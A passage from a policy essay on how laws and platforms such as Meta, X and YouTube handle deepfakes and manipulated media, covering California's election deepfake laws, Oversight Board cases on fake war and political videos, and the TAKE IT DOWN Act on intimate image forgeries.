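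Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the rule about text size, but he thought the rest of the labeling requirement would still be unconstitutional. If only that requirement had survived, satirists would have had to label their work, but people who seriously meant to deceive would not.

The injunction prevents California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs only.

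AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to give residents a way to report deceptive election content and to reply within 36 hours. Within 72 hours, platforms had to remove or label any content the law covered. They also had to find and remove copies of content they had already taken down. The law exempted satire and parody, even without a label, but defined neither term, so a platform's staff would have had three days to decide whether the Harris video was a parody.

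Platforms would also have had to establish what was true. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, a legislative committee noted that platforms would need to find out whether the person shown was a candidate, when the election was, and whether the candidate had really said or done what was shown. Rumble, one of the group's clients, told the court that its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, that it reviews content manually, and that it knows of no software that can identify "materially deceptive" content. Rumble had an interest in making the task sound impossible, but the committee's list seems accurate.

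Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 on a different ground. He held that it was overridden by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which courts generally can't treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Courthouse News reported that he did not rule on the free-speech arguments. The ruling covered only X and Rumble, but California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, which includes social media platforms.

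California appealed in September 2025, and in January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to reinstate AB 2655. X replied that the law would force platforms to adopt a government system for regulating political content, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The other plaintiffs replied in March and also asked the judges to find that the law violates the First Amendment. A ruling on that question would matter well beyond California. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled in favour of a political action committee accused of breaking that state's new law on AI deepfakes in elections, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

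### Official posts defended as jokes

Kohls was a private citizen making fun of a powerful person, but since 2025 powerful people have used the same defence for their own AI media.

On 29 September 2025, President Trump posted an AI video of two Democratic leaders in Congress, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. In the video, Jeffries wore a cartoonish sombrero and moustache, while an imitation of Schumer's voice insulted his own party. Vice President JD Vance said the president was joking. In October, Trump posted an AI video in which he wore a crown and flew a fighter jet that dumped brown sludge on protesters. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended it as satire. Newsom had wanted to outlaw the Harris video, but by then his press office was posting AI images mocking Trump.

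The video of the president bombing a crowd with sludge is unlikely to mislead anyone. The video of Schumer and Jeffries is less clear. The sombrero is the best clue that it is a joke, but nothing about the voice shows this, so someone who only heard the audio could be misled.

Other official posts contained no obvious joke. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm published a realistic AI video of Schumer saying "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. He had used those words in an interview, but the footage was invented. The video carried a small notice about AI. Facebook's 2020 ban might not have covered it, because the ban applied to words that a person had never said.

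In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in which she appeared to be sobbing. Federal agents had arrested her after a protest at a church in Minnesota. The Secretary of Homeland Security had already posted a version in which her face was calm. A White House spokesman responded to criticism by writing that "the memes will continue".

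None of Meta's three cues would have helped a viewer here. The alteration was not obvious, the post had no disclaimer, and people do cry when they are arrested. The government account made the picture more believable, because many people expect a government to publish genuine photographs of its arrests. The only evidence that the picture was a joke was what the people who posted it said afterwards. If a platform accepts that evidence, its satire exemption will cover any fake whose author says it was a joke.

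### The case against judging deception at all

Some critics think that neither governments nor platforms should decide which political media are deceptive. This view has strong legal support in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects many false statements, including some deliberate ones. In his 2024 order, Mendez cited Justice Samuel Alito's warning about the danger of making the state "the arbiter of truth" in some areas, and counted politics among them.

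Part of the danger is bias. AB 2839 covered fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, so a campaign could have faked a cheering crowd for its candidate, but its opponents could not have faked a hostile one. Politicians can also use reporting systems against their critics. A platform that faces penalties for leaving deceptive content up, but none for removing jokes, has a reason to remove jokes. Alliance Defending Freedom cites a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union, which often opposes it in court, that platforms would censor aggressively out of caution.

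Critics propose counter-speech instead, which means answering a falsehood rather than suppressing it. Summarizing the group's appeal brief, Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) calls counter-speech "a viable and effective remedy". Mendez took the same view. California's expert argued that political deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' expert, who described Community Notes and X's AI system, Grok, as solutions that already worked at scale.

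He was probably too optimistic. In the Community Notes data that Chrysidis and colleagues analysed, raters never reached a verdict on most of the misleading AI videos, and a note on one video doesn't appear on its copies. Counter-speech did work in that a great many people learned from Newsom's complaint and the lawsuit that the Harris video was fake, but a video that slows down a small-town mayor's speech won't get that kind of attention before polling day.

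The free-speech argument is also much stronger against laws than against platforms' own rules, because the First Amendment restricts governments. Alliance Defending Freedom itself argues that AB 2655 interferes with Rumble's right to make its own decisions about content, and the same right allows Meta or YouTube to label a deepfake. But very large platforms have a lot of power over political debate, which is why the Oversight Board holds Meta to human rights standards. The Board says that under those standards, Meta shouldn't restrict something just because it misleads people.

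But the Board thinks that altered media differ from ordinary falsehoods. It argues that people have always known that words may be lies, whereas pictures, and especially video and audio, have "a false veneer of credibility". It considers labels a form of counter-speech because a platform can use them to tell viewers that someone has altered a recording without giving an opinion on the message. It also warns that removing a video can create distrust and lead to accusations of a cover-up.

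This reply works less well for satire. Software or a forensic expert may be able to show that a voice is synthetic, but someone has to interpret a video to decide whether it is satire, which brings back the risk of political bias. Platforms could avoid most of this problem by exempting satire from removal but not from labels. A moderator would then only have to decide whether the clip could pass for a real recording without its title or caption. The Harris advertisement and the picture of Levy Armstrong would both get a short notice that the voice or face was altered, and the video of the sludge-dropping jet would not need one.

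Kohls had already put "parody" in his title, in capitals, so a small label on the video would have repeated what he was telling his own viewers, and it would still have been there when Musk shared it. Some satirists would object that even a short notice spoils the effect, and a few jokes do depend on fooling people for a moment.

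## Setting the harm threshold and the response

Once a moderator has decided that viewers will mistake a fake video for a real one, the platform still has to judge how much harm the video could do. Under most rules, the platform removes the video only if it expects serious harm, and otherwise labels it or leaves it alone.

### Three harm tests

Meta's threshold is highest for removal. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's misinformation rules let it remove false claims that are likely to "directly contribute to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm". "Expert partners" outside the company must judge that likelihood. Meta also removes claims that interfere with political processes.

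The threshold for a high-risk label is lower. The media must be realistic and digitally created or altered, and it must pose a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important. X's 2023 rule had a third test, which counted "widespread confusion on public issues" as a harm in itself that could justify a label or removal.

Of the three tests, only the one for physical harm depends on what people might do after believing a video. Under the other two, the false belief itself counts as harm if the subject is important or enough people are confused. Moderators can then apply the policy without predicting what viewers will do, though they still have to decide which subjects are important.

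The slowed recording of the sober mayor does not meet the physical-harm test. It probably does not meet X's test either, because confusion in one small town is hardly widespread. Under Meta's labelling test, the result depends on whether "the public" can mean the town's residents. If it can, there is a strong case for labelling a fake that makes a candidate seem drunk a week before the vote. If "the public" means a whole country, hardly any fake of a local politician would qualify.

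Another hard case comes from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran, and forensic analysts later judged that AI had probably generated it. People who believed the video were right that the prison had been attacked, so it is unclear whether the video "materially" deceived them. It probably should count as material deception, because people use such footage to judge how precise an attack was and who was in the way.

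### Why the Board wants more than deception

The Oversight Board thinks that misleading people is not a good enough reason for platforms to restrict a post. It reviews Meta's decisions against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That treaty binds governments, but Meta has committed to UN principles under which companies should respect the same rights.

Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must meet three conditions. The rule must be clear enough for people to follow. It must serve one of a limited set of aims, such as protecting other people's safety or rights. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a company should choose the least intrusive measure that works.

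Preventing deception is not one of those aims. The Oversight Board wrote in the Biden case, and again in 2026, that it is "not, in and of itself, a legitimate reason to restrict freedom of expression". When the Board published the Biden decision, co-chair Michael McConnell said that political speech "must be unwaveringly protected", including some false claims that are "not demonstrably harmful". Politicians and their supporters often exaggerate, so a platform that could suppress anything misleading could suppress much ordinary campaigning.

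A harm test can supply the missing legitimate aim, and the physical-harm test clearly does. The high-risk label is harder to justify. The Board considers it proportionate because it is much less intrusive than removal, but a proportionate measure still needs a legitimate aim. In its 2026 decision on a fake war video, the Board named only one, preventing physical harm, and it had already found that the video was unlikely to cause any. The best aim for the label is probably to protect the right to seek and receive information, which is also part of Article 19. The Board stressed how much civilians need reliable information in wartime, especially during internet blackouts, but it didn't explicitly connect that need to a legitimate aim for the label.

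### Meta's three labels

Meta has never published a full description of its labels for manipulated media. The only detailed public account is in the Board's decisions:

- **AI info** means that AI made or altered the content. It has no harm test. Software adds the label to still images with the right metadata, but for video and audio Meta relies on the uploader to disclose AI use or on a referral to its policy staff.
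- **High Risk** is for realistic media that meets the test about deceiving the public and shows reliable signs of digital alteration by any technique. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it.
- **High Risk AI** has the same conditions, plus reliable signs that someone used AI. It is also reserved for the in-house teams.

Those teams see a post only when it is escalated to them from ordinary moderation, which the Board says happens infrequently. The number of high-risk labels therefore depends much more on how many posts reach this small group than on how many deserve a label. When the teams examine a post, they can rely on news reports or fact-checkers who cite a technical basis, such as a detection model or a forensic expert.

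Even Meta's most serious label has mild consequences. Meta does not automatically demote the labeled post or remove it from recommendations. People who try to reshare it may see a pop-up, and some may then decide not to share. The pop-up's wording depends on whether the content was made with AI.

Outside the United States, a fact-checker's rating can also reduce a post's reach. A video that Meta's own staff judge particularly likely to deceive the public therefore keeps its reach, but can lose it if an outside fact-checker rates it false. Meta's staff must decide that a post is likely to deceive people before they can apply a high-risk label, so the label also depends on a judgment, though Meta may see labels as information and ratings as verdicts on the truth.

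### The fake video of Haifa

On 13 June 2025, Israel launched air strikes on Iranian nuclear and military sites, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities. Two days later, a self-described news page on Facebook with 161,000 followers posted a video of smoke and wrecked buildings. Text on the video read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", presumably referring to the city in northern Israel. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The caption mixed phrases about the war with unrelated hashtags.

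The post received more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated, and white birds flew through it unrealistically. The news agency AFP had identified a nearly identical TikTok video as an AI fake.

Six users reported the post nine times in total, but Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review. Meta's software also queued it for fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never got to it, which was not unusual because they receive more posts than they can review. AFP's rating of the similar video might have carried over to this post, but Meta copies ratings only to identical and near-identical posts, and the added text may have made this one too different.

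One of the six users appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform. The complaint did not clearly show that the user knew the video was fake.

After the Board took the case, Meta defended leaving the post up without a label. It argued against removal by pointing out that no outside partner had flagged the video or any related trend. Its policy teams had looked at the post only after the Board selected it, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent.

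In its decision of 10 March 2026, the Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video but criticised the company for not making its own assessment of the harm. The Board found that the video had probably added to people's distress, because it exaggerated the damage at a time when missiles were falling near Haifa. But it found the video unlikely to drive Israeli civilians to violence or to influence how their government responded.

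The Oversight Board overturned the decision not to label. A page posing as a news outlet had presented invented destruction as live footage from a city under attack, and the Board thought this called for a High Risk AI label. It described the danger as "a material risk of misleading the public", which sounds like a lower threshold than Meta's "particularly high risk of materially deceiving" the public. The Board had similarly referred to a "significant potential to deceive users" in the case of the pro-Duterte protest video. It may only be paraphrasing loosely. But if Meta's staff take the published words literally and the Board doesn't, the two will keep reaching different results.

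Meta's claim that it was too late to add a label is partly reasonable, since few people scroll back to a war video from months earlier. But the published rule contains no time limit, and Meta was late only because nobody had reviewed the post. If delay is a reason not to label, platforms that review posts more slowly will have to label fewer of them. The Board also found several versions of the video, and screenshots from it, circulating unlabeled on Meta's platforms weeks later.

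In 2024 Meta agreed in full to label every identical copy of a manipulated video. The next year, the Oversight Board called Meta's inconsistent enforcement of its rules "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*. When the Board again asked Meta to label all posts with the same manipulated media, Meta agreed only in part.

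The Haifa video eventually came down for reasons unrelated to what it showed. The Board noticed obvious signs of deception around the page and asked Meta who was running it. Meta investigated and permanently disabled the accounts of three administrators, which removed the page and the video. One administrator had misrepresented their identity, another's account belonged to the same person or organisation as an account Meta had already disabled, and the third had broken the spam rules by artificially inflating engagement. Before its removal, the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme.

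Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol for both countries, which gives staff additional measures and resources. It had also designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. Neither step changed the automated moderation, which kept using its existing models and thresholds. The Board was concerned that Meta had investigated the page only when asked, since enforcing its rules on account behaviour could have prevented the harm.

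### What Meta did with the recommendations

The Board made seven recommendations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta first said it would make the changes when "it is technically and operationally possible to do so". WITNESS, a human rights group that had submitted a comment on the case, said the decision's real impact would depend on what Meta did next. Meta gave detailed replies on 8 May, which appear in its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

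| What the Board asked for | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| A separate standard for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Review of dangerous misinformation that doesn't depend on outside partners | Already does this |
| Far more frequent high-risk labels, with referrals from software and ordinary reviewers | Assessing feasibility |
| A public explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose | Assessing feasibility |
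| Content Credentials that users can see wherever the data exists | Agreed in part |
| Provenance data and invisible watermarks on everything Meta's AI tools make | Agreed in part |
| Better detection of AI-generated video, audio and images | Agreed in part, and marked complete |

The reply about outside partners is hard to reconcile with the case, in which Meta had relied on the fact that no partner had warned it. Mansour explains that Meta works with experts before critical events to list "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", so that it can enforce its rules against those claims at scale. These lists should help with elections, which are scheduled in advance, but they are less useful when a war starts suddenly.

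More frequent labelling would have made the most difference to the Haifa video, but Meta has not committed to it. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations had remained under feasibility assessment for more than two years, although Meta has fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

The Oversight Board also wanted a count of the high-risk labels that Meta attached in each quarter of 2026. The Board anticipated an excuse, writing in its decision that Meta could report this figure without knowing how many posts it had left unlabelled. Even the count alone would show whether Meta uses the labels routinely or only a few times a month.

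### The faked Scottish councillor

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short, apparently AI-generated video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. It showed her saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women", since white people did the same. The portrayal was realistic, though the sound didn't quite match her face.

According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, the video was part of an album that also included a video of a protester with what seemed to be AI-generated audio, and an apparently genuine photograph of several named women, including the councillor, with anti-far-right signs. The caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without offering evidence. The album and the video together had more than 5,000 views and just over ten shares.

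The councillor and another user reported the post as bullying and harassment. Nobody at Meta reviewed the post, either then or when both appealed. The other user then appealed to the Board, saying the video could endanger the councillor, who had supported housing for asylum seekers. Counter-protesters like her had already reported threats and intimidation.

Meta then examined the post and found no violation. Its bullying rules let private adults, but not public figures, have unwanted manipulated images of themselves removed. It read the line about rape as a claim about some refugees rather than all of them. It also noted that no Trusted Partner had flagged the video as likely to cause imminent harm, and that the post did not interfere with an election.

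Meta also decided against any AI label, saying the post had appeared outside an election or crisis, was satirical, and had received little engagement. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta wrote on its own page that the video "seems intended for comedic effect". The rest of the album makes that doubtful, because it includes a real photograph of the video's target, names her friends and accuses her of a crime.

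The engagement argument is also weak in the case of a local politician. Five thousand views is very little on Facebook, but if the viewers were local, they could have been a large share of the people she represents.

Meta had also cited timing in the pro-Duterte case, and did so again with an AI video of a Hungarian politician, posted "well in advance of a critical event", according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. The Haifa video appeared in the middle of a war, but the moment had passed by the time Meta looked at it. A post therefore has to appear close to a critical event and reach the policy teams before the event is over, and few posts will meet both conditions.

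In a comment on the Hungarian case, EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, argued that neither satirical intent nor distance from an election should exempt AI content from labels. It wanted a label on any AI content that posed a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That standard would cover many more posts and require more reviewers. But a mistaken label does limited damage, since Meta's labels don't reduce a post's reach.

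### One clip under several rules

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor video as hate speech. Its members disagreed about that decision and about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech.

| Rule | Meta | Board majority | Minority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | No violation, because the claim was about some refugees | Remove, because it accuses refugees as a group of serious crimes | No violation, because the target was the politician's supposed views |
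| Misinformation: removal | No | No | Yes, because the harm was grave and Meta applies few labels |
| Misinformation: label | None | High Risk AI | AI info only |
| Bullying and harassment | No violation by the standard for public figures | Same | None |

Members agreed on what the video showed and thought it was probably made with AI, but they disagreed about which harm mattered most. Those who focused on refugees saw hate speech, those who focused on the councillor saw political speech about an elected official, and those concerned about voters and other viewers saw a deceptive recording on a matter of public importance. Each description fits the clip, but they lead to responses ranging from removal to a small notice.

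The ground for removal was hate speech, which the rules prohibit whether or not AI was used. A user who typed the same accusation against refugees would presumably have broken the same rule. If the fake councillor had instead confessed to taking bribes, the hate speech rule would not have applied, and the majority's approach to misinformation would have left the video up with a label, even though that version might well have been worse for the real councillor.

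The minority that favoured the AI info label had a reasonable case, because the label would have been accurate and Meta could have applied it without deciding how dangerous the video was. But people also use AI for subtitles and noise removal, so a viewer who saw the label might not have realised that the councillor had never said the words. Oddly, Meta's experts did not apply even this label, although they thought the video appeared to be AI-generated and the label has no harm test.

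The members who would have removed the video as misinformation argued partly that Meta seldom labels anything. This argument doesn't work for a single post, because anyone who has examined the post closely enough to remove it could label it instead. It makes more sense as an objection to the policy, because as long as labels remain rare, a rule that prescribes them will in practice leave most deceptive posts up with no warning.

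The majority wanted Meta to allow high-risk labels in more circumstances and do more to slow the spread of deceptive AI content. It also asked for stronger penalties for accounts that repeatedly share such content, and for data on when Meta applies AI labels. On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine recommendations across the two cases, and Meta had 60 days to respond to them. Meta's list of replies, updated in August, predates both rulings.

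### Penalties for failing to disclose

Meta warns that failing to disclose realistic altered or AI-generated video and audio "may" lead to penalties, but doesn't publish the penalties. It told the Board that it penalises users only after repeated failures, and only when a case reaches its in-house teams. It may then limit the distribution of their content or temporarily suspend some account features.

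Penalizing only repeated failures protects people who forget or misunderstand the rule. But the penalty also depends on an escalation, and the Haifa post was reported nine times without reaching Meta's policy teams. A small chance of a temporary suspension will hardly deter anyone who is trying to deceive. The page behind the Haifa post was eligible to earn money from its audience, and admitting that the footage was fake would have undermined its pose as a news outlet.

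The Board asked Meta to publish its criteria for penalties, which features it suspends, and for how long. Publishing these rules would be fairer to ordinary users, who can't tell now whether forgetting a label will bring a penalty. It would deter deceptive pages only if Meta also caught more of them. X aimed its penalty for undisclosed AI war videos at creators who earn money on the platform, which at least targets people with a financial reason to post fakes.

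### Remove, demote, label or penalise

Removal makes the most sense when a post would still do harm if every viewer knew it was fake. The line about refugees in the councillor video is no less hateful with an AI label. The Haifa video did harm mainly because people believed it, and a prominent label could have prevented much of that harm if viewers had seen it in time. When Meta ended most removals in 2024, its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* argued that labels and context avoided "unnecessarily restricting freedom of speech". That is a good reason to prefer labels for posts that do harm mainly by being believed, provided that Meta applies them.

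Some Board members thought labels alone were not enough in wartime. They argued that "imminent physical harm" leaves out slower harm, such as depriving people of the reliable information they need to hold governments to account. They wanted Meta to demote posts with a High Risk AI label or stop recommending them.

Demotion has its own risks. The poster may never find out, and a mistaken demotion could bury genuine footage from a place where few journalists can work. Temporary demotion is less risky. Outside the United States, some of Meta's systems already reduce a suspected post's reach while it waits for fact-checkers. Doing the same for any realistic war video that is spreading fast and has drawn several reports would give reviewers time to check it. Meta should set a deadline, though, because fact-checkers may never reach the post, and an open-ended demotion would penalize the poster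 without a decision.

Account penalties work best against pages like the one behind the Haifa video. Moderators can establish that somebody is running a network of fake accounts without deciding whether a particular explosion happened. But disabling a page also deletes its harmless posts and does nothing about copies on other pages. If a page is run for money, removing its ability to earn would be a milder first step.

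None of this would do much about someone who posts a single fake under their own name. If the slowed video of the mayor appeared a week before the election, Meta could demote it for a day or two while someone compared it with the town's original recording. It could then restore the video's reach with a label saying the footage was slowed down. Removal would be excessive, and an account penalty would make sense only if the poster did it again.

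## Rules written for one kind of victim: intimate images, likeness and scams

A platform that writes separate rules for particular kinds of victims, instead of one rule for all manipulated media, can avoid some of the guesswork about whether viewers will be fooled. Its moderators would then check whether an identifiable person had agreed to an image, or whether someone was using it to cheat people out of money. The person shown in a fake sexual image can usually say whether they consented, and their answer doesn't depend on whether the image fools anyone.

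A rule limited to sexual images would still cover a large share of deepfakes. In 2023 the company Security Hero found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% targeted women, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. The figures are old, but they show how much fact-checkers' counts leave out, since fact-checkers seldom have reason to examine pornography.

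### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images, real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal requirement on 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*.

The Act calls a fake a "digital forgery". The term covers fakes made with any software or other technology, so a picture pasted together by hand in a photo editor counts as much as an AI image. To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the adult did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. They must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the content is not "a matter of public concern". Consent has to be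 "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and agreeing to the making of an image doesn't count as agreeing to its publication. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The definition of a forgery still includes a deception test, because a reasonable person must find the image "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". Someone who stamped "AI" across a fake before posting it could argue in their defense that no reasonable person would take it for a real photograph, even though the victim might be just as humiliated. The Oversight Board, in contrast, holds in its reasoning about Meta's rules that the harm comes from people sharing and viewing such images, not only from believing them, and that a label is therefore not enough.

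A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a signed request from the person shown or someone authorised to act for her. The request must include contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies. It doesn't have to weigh the poster's motives or the picture's news value, because the conditions about harm and public concern apply only to the crime.

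Removing images this quickly risks removing lawful ones. The U.S. Congress protected platforms from liability for good-faith removals when an image appears to have been published unlawfully, even if it later proves lawful. It gave the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. A platform that ignores a valid request risks penalties, so its safest course is to accept almost every request. Someone could exploit this to hide a genuine and newsworthy picture. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, so the victim may have to file another request for a cropped or mirrored version.

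### What counts as intimate

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that Congress took its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" from an earlier law. The definition includes sexually explicit conduct. *everything you need to know about the take it down act*, a guide from the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg, also lists displays of the genitals, the anus and, in a sexual context, the pubic area.

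In early 2026, X came under scrutiny because people were using Grok to make sexualised edits of photographs of real people. Many of the edits put a clothed woman in a bikini or underwear. An edit like that probably falls outside the Act because it may show no more of her body than an ordinary beach photo, even though she didn't consent to it. That February, 61 data protection and privacy authorities warned that image generators built into social media had enabled people to make intimate and defamatory images of real people.

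X supplied the tool and hosted the results, so it had users' requests as evidence, which other platforms lack. A moderator who sees only the finished picture may not know that it was edited, but a request to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph makes the purpose obvious, and the company can refuse it before the picture is made.

Meta's definition of intimacy is broader than the Act's but varies between its policies. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman whose underwear was visible in a few frames. Meta told the Board that she was "near nude" under its policy on sexual exploitation, which counts lingerie and sleepwear, but not under its policies on nudity and harassment. It said the broad definition helps it find intimate images shared without consent, while the narrow one helps it avoid removing harmless pictures.

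That is a sensible reason for having two definitions, but together they left a gap. The harassment rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" needs no evidence about consent, but its definition of near nudity was too narrow to cover this video. The sexual exploitation rule covered this kind of near nudity, but Meta could apply it only with evidence that the woman had not agreed.

### Who can report a lack of consent

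Under the sexual exploitation rule, Meta removes an image if it meets three conditions:

- It is non-commercial and comes from a private setting.
- It shows someone nude or nearly nude, in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose.
- There is a sign that the person did not consent to sharing it, such as a vengeful caption, a report from the person shown, or information from the police, the media or a survivor's representative.

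Two users reported the Instagram video. One of them later told the Board that it impersonated a friend, who had already closed her own account. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", and that if she had reported the video herself, it would have broken the rule. So whether the video broke the rule depended on who reported it. Meta restricted it to adults, but the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* points out that the harm to the woman is the same whatever the viewer's age.

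Meta does not rely on friends' reports because it cannot reliably check whether the person shown authorised them. It worries about removing images that consenting adults chose to share, and a jealous former partner could abuse such a system. In June 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and suggested, as a compromise, letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report intimate images for them. This should help people who expect trouble, but few others will name anyone in advance. It may not help people without accounts, so some Board members also wanted Meta to accept reports from users who recognise them.

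The Board also wanted Meta to treat AI-generated sexual impersonation as non-consensual by default. It had made a similar proposal in 2024, when it accepted that Meta would occasionally remove an image made with consent. That seems acceptable given how harmful sexual impersonation is.

Even with that presumption, Meta would have to establish that the image shows a real person, because software can generate people who don't exist. The Board suggested looking for clues in captions, comments and page titles. If there were none and the poster had disclosed the use of AI, Meta might conclude that nobody real was involved. An abuser could exploit this by leaving out the victim's name and disclosing the use of AI, even though people who knew her would still recognise her.

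Victims who aren't famous have the most trouble proving a lack of consent. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, from 2024, concerned explicit AI images resembling two public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had relied on media reports to add the image of the American woman to a database it uses to find copies. It had no such reports about the image of the Indian woman and did not add it until the Board asked why. Few private people could expect press coverage of a fake.

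### A person's face and voice

If the rule did not require nudity or a sexual pose, it would cover any use of someone's likeness without permission. The Integrity Institute considers a fabricated likeness a violation of autonomy whether or not it is sexual. A rule limited to nudity would miss a fake showing a fully clothed woman in public with men, which experts told the Board can lead to ostracism, forced marriage or violence in some conservative communities.

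Since 2024, YouTube has accepted privacy complaints from people about AI content that looks or sounds like them. A lack of consent doesn't settle a complaint, because YouTube also considers whether the person is identifiable, whether the content is realistic, and whether it is parody or has value to the public.

In October 2025, YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators who earn money on the site. Creators prove their identity and record a short video of their face, and software then searches for other videos that seem to show it. They review the matches and decide whether to request removal. SentiSense's *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy* mentions a YouTube tool, introduced by March 2026, that helps public figures report fake videos.

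Likeness detection saves people from searching for copies themselves. But a match shows only that a face appears in a video. The video might be a genuine news report, or an AI advertisement that the person was paid to approve, so somebody still has to judge each match. The tool protects only people who have enrolled.

The Board considered recommending opt-in face matching for intimate images but decided against it because of concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias. To find one enrolled face, the software has to scan the faces of many people who never agreed to take part. That concern is legitimate, but the Board's alternatives still depend on somebody finding each image.

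### The campaigner and the private-person test

The Oversight Board's decision on a young Muslim campaigner shows how a harassment rule can fail when there is no nudity. She had given a news interview about women's health education. Someone altered the footage so that she seemed to announce her appointment to an official health role, exercise ridiculously and give diet advice while eating junk food.

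Meta left up an AI-generated video of a campaigner. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company's harassment policy prohibits "unwanted manipulated imagery" of some people but does not protect them from having their "actions or conduct" fabricated. This reading is strange, because most people would assume that a rule on manipulated images covered fabricated conduct.

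On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as bullying and harassment. The video was part of a series mocking the campaigner, and some of the material had tens of millions of views, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*. The Board advised Meta to widen the rule to cover fakes that attribute words or actions to private individuals. Kitson counts 12 recommendations across this case and the faked Scottish councillor's, nine of them in the councillor's case, which may be why Constantin gives a total of nine.

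Widening the rule would not settle who counts as private. Under Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy, private adults get this protection only if they report the image themselves. The protection does not cover people known mainly for activism or those who "become famous through involuntary means", whom Meta puts in a separate group. Under a literal reading, a woman could lose the protection because a fake video had made her famous.

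Meta defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. The councillor held only local office, so she doesn't seem to fit the published definition unless she received substantial news coverage. The Oversight Board still agreed that she was a public figure with less protection from harassment. The mayor whose speech someone slowed down doesn't seem to fit the definition either, without similar coverage.

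A consent rule for all likenesses would let politicians block parody and criticism of themselves. Kamala Harris, for example, would almost certainly not have approved the parody advertisement that imitated her voice. The rule would therefore need exceptions for satire, criticism and news, and moderators would again have to interpret videos to decide which exceptions apply.

### Faked endorsements and appeals for money

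Fraud rules protect the viewers who might pay, but a celebrity whose face appears in a fake endorsement is a victim too. In 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta over a manipulated video that seemed to show a celebrity promoting gambling. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake*, the Board thought Meta was probably leaving up a significant amount of scam content to avoid removing a few genuine celebrity endorsements. Meta had not authorised its ordinary reviewers to enforce the relevant ban.

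Meta's caution seems misplaced here. A platform can ask whoever posted the endorsement to prove that the celebrity agreed to it, and a genuine business should have a contract. Holding back a real endorsement delays a promotion, but people may lose money they can't recover if the platform lets a fake one through.

An AI-generated video of a Buddhist monk was harder to judge because it did not imitate a known individual. A Facebook page posted it in January 2026, during a real peace march by monks across the United States. The monk appeared to be one of the marchers, described a hard day's walking, and asked for "warmth, love and prayers". The caption asked for support and linked to a Patreon page offering paid subscriptions. The post had over 100,000 views.

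Meta's *Potentially Misleading AI Donation Campaign Video* (2026) lists the reasons Meta did not consider the video fraud. The request was not urgent, the post contained no payment details, and the poster disclosed elsewhere that AI was used. The disclaimers were not in the video itself but on the Facebook page, whose bio said "AI narrator", and on the Patreon page, which was labelled an "Unofficial fan project" with no real affiliations.

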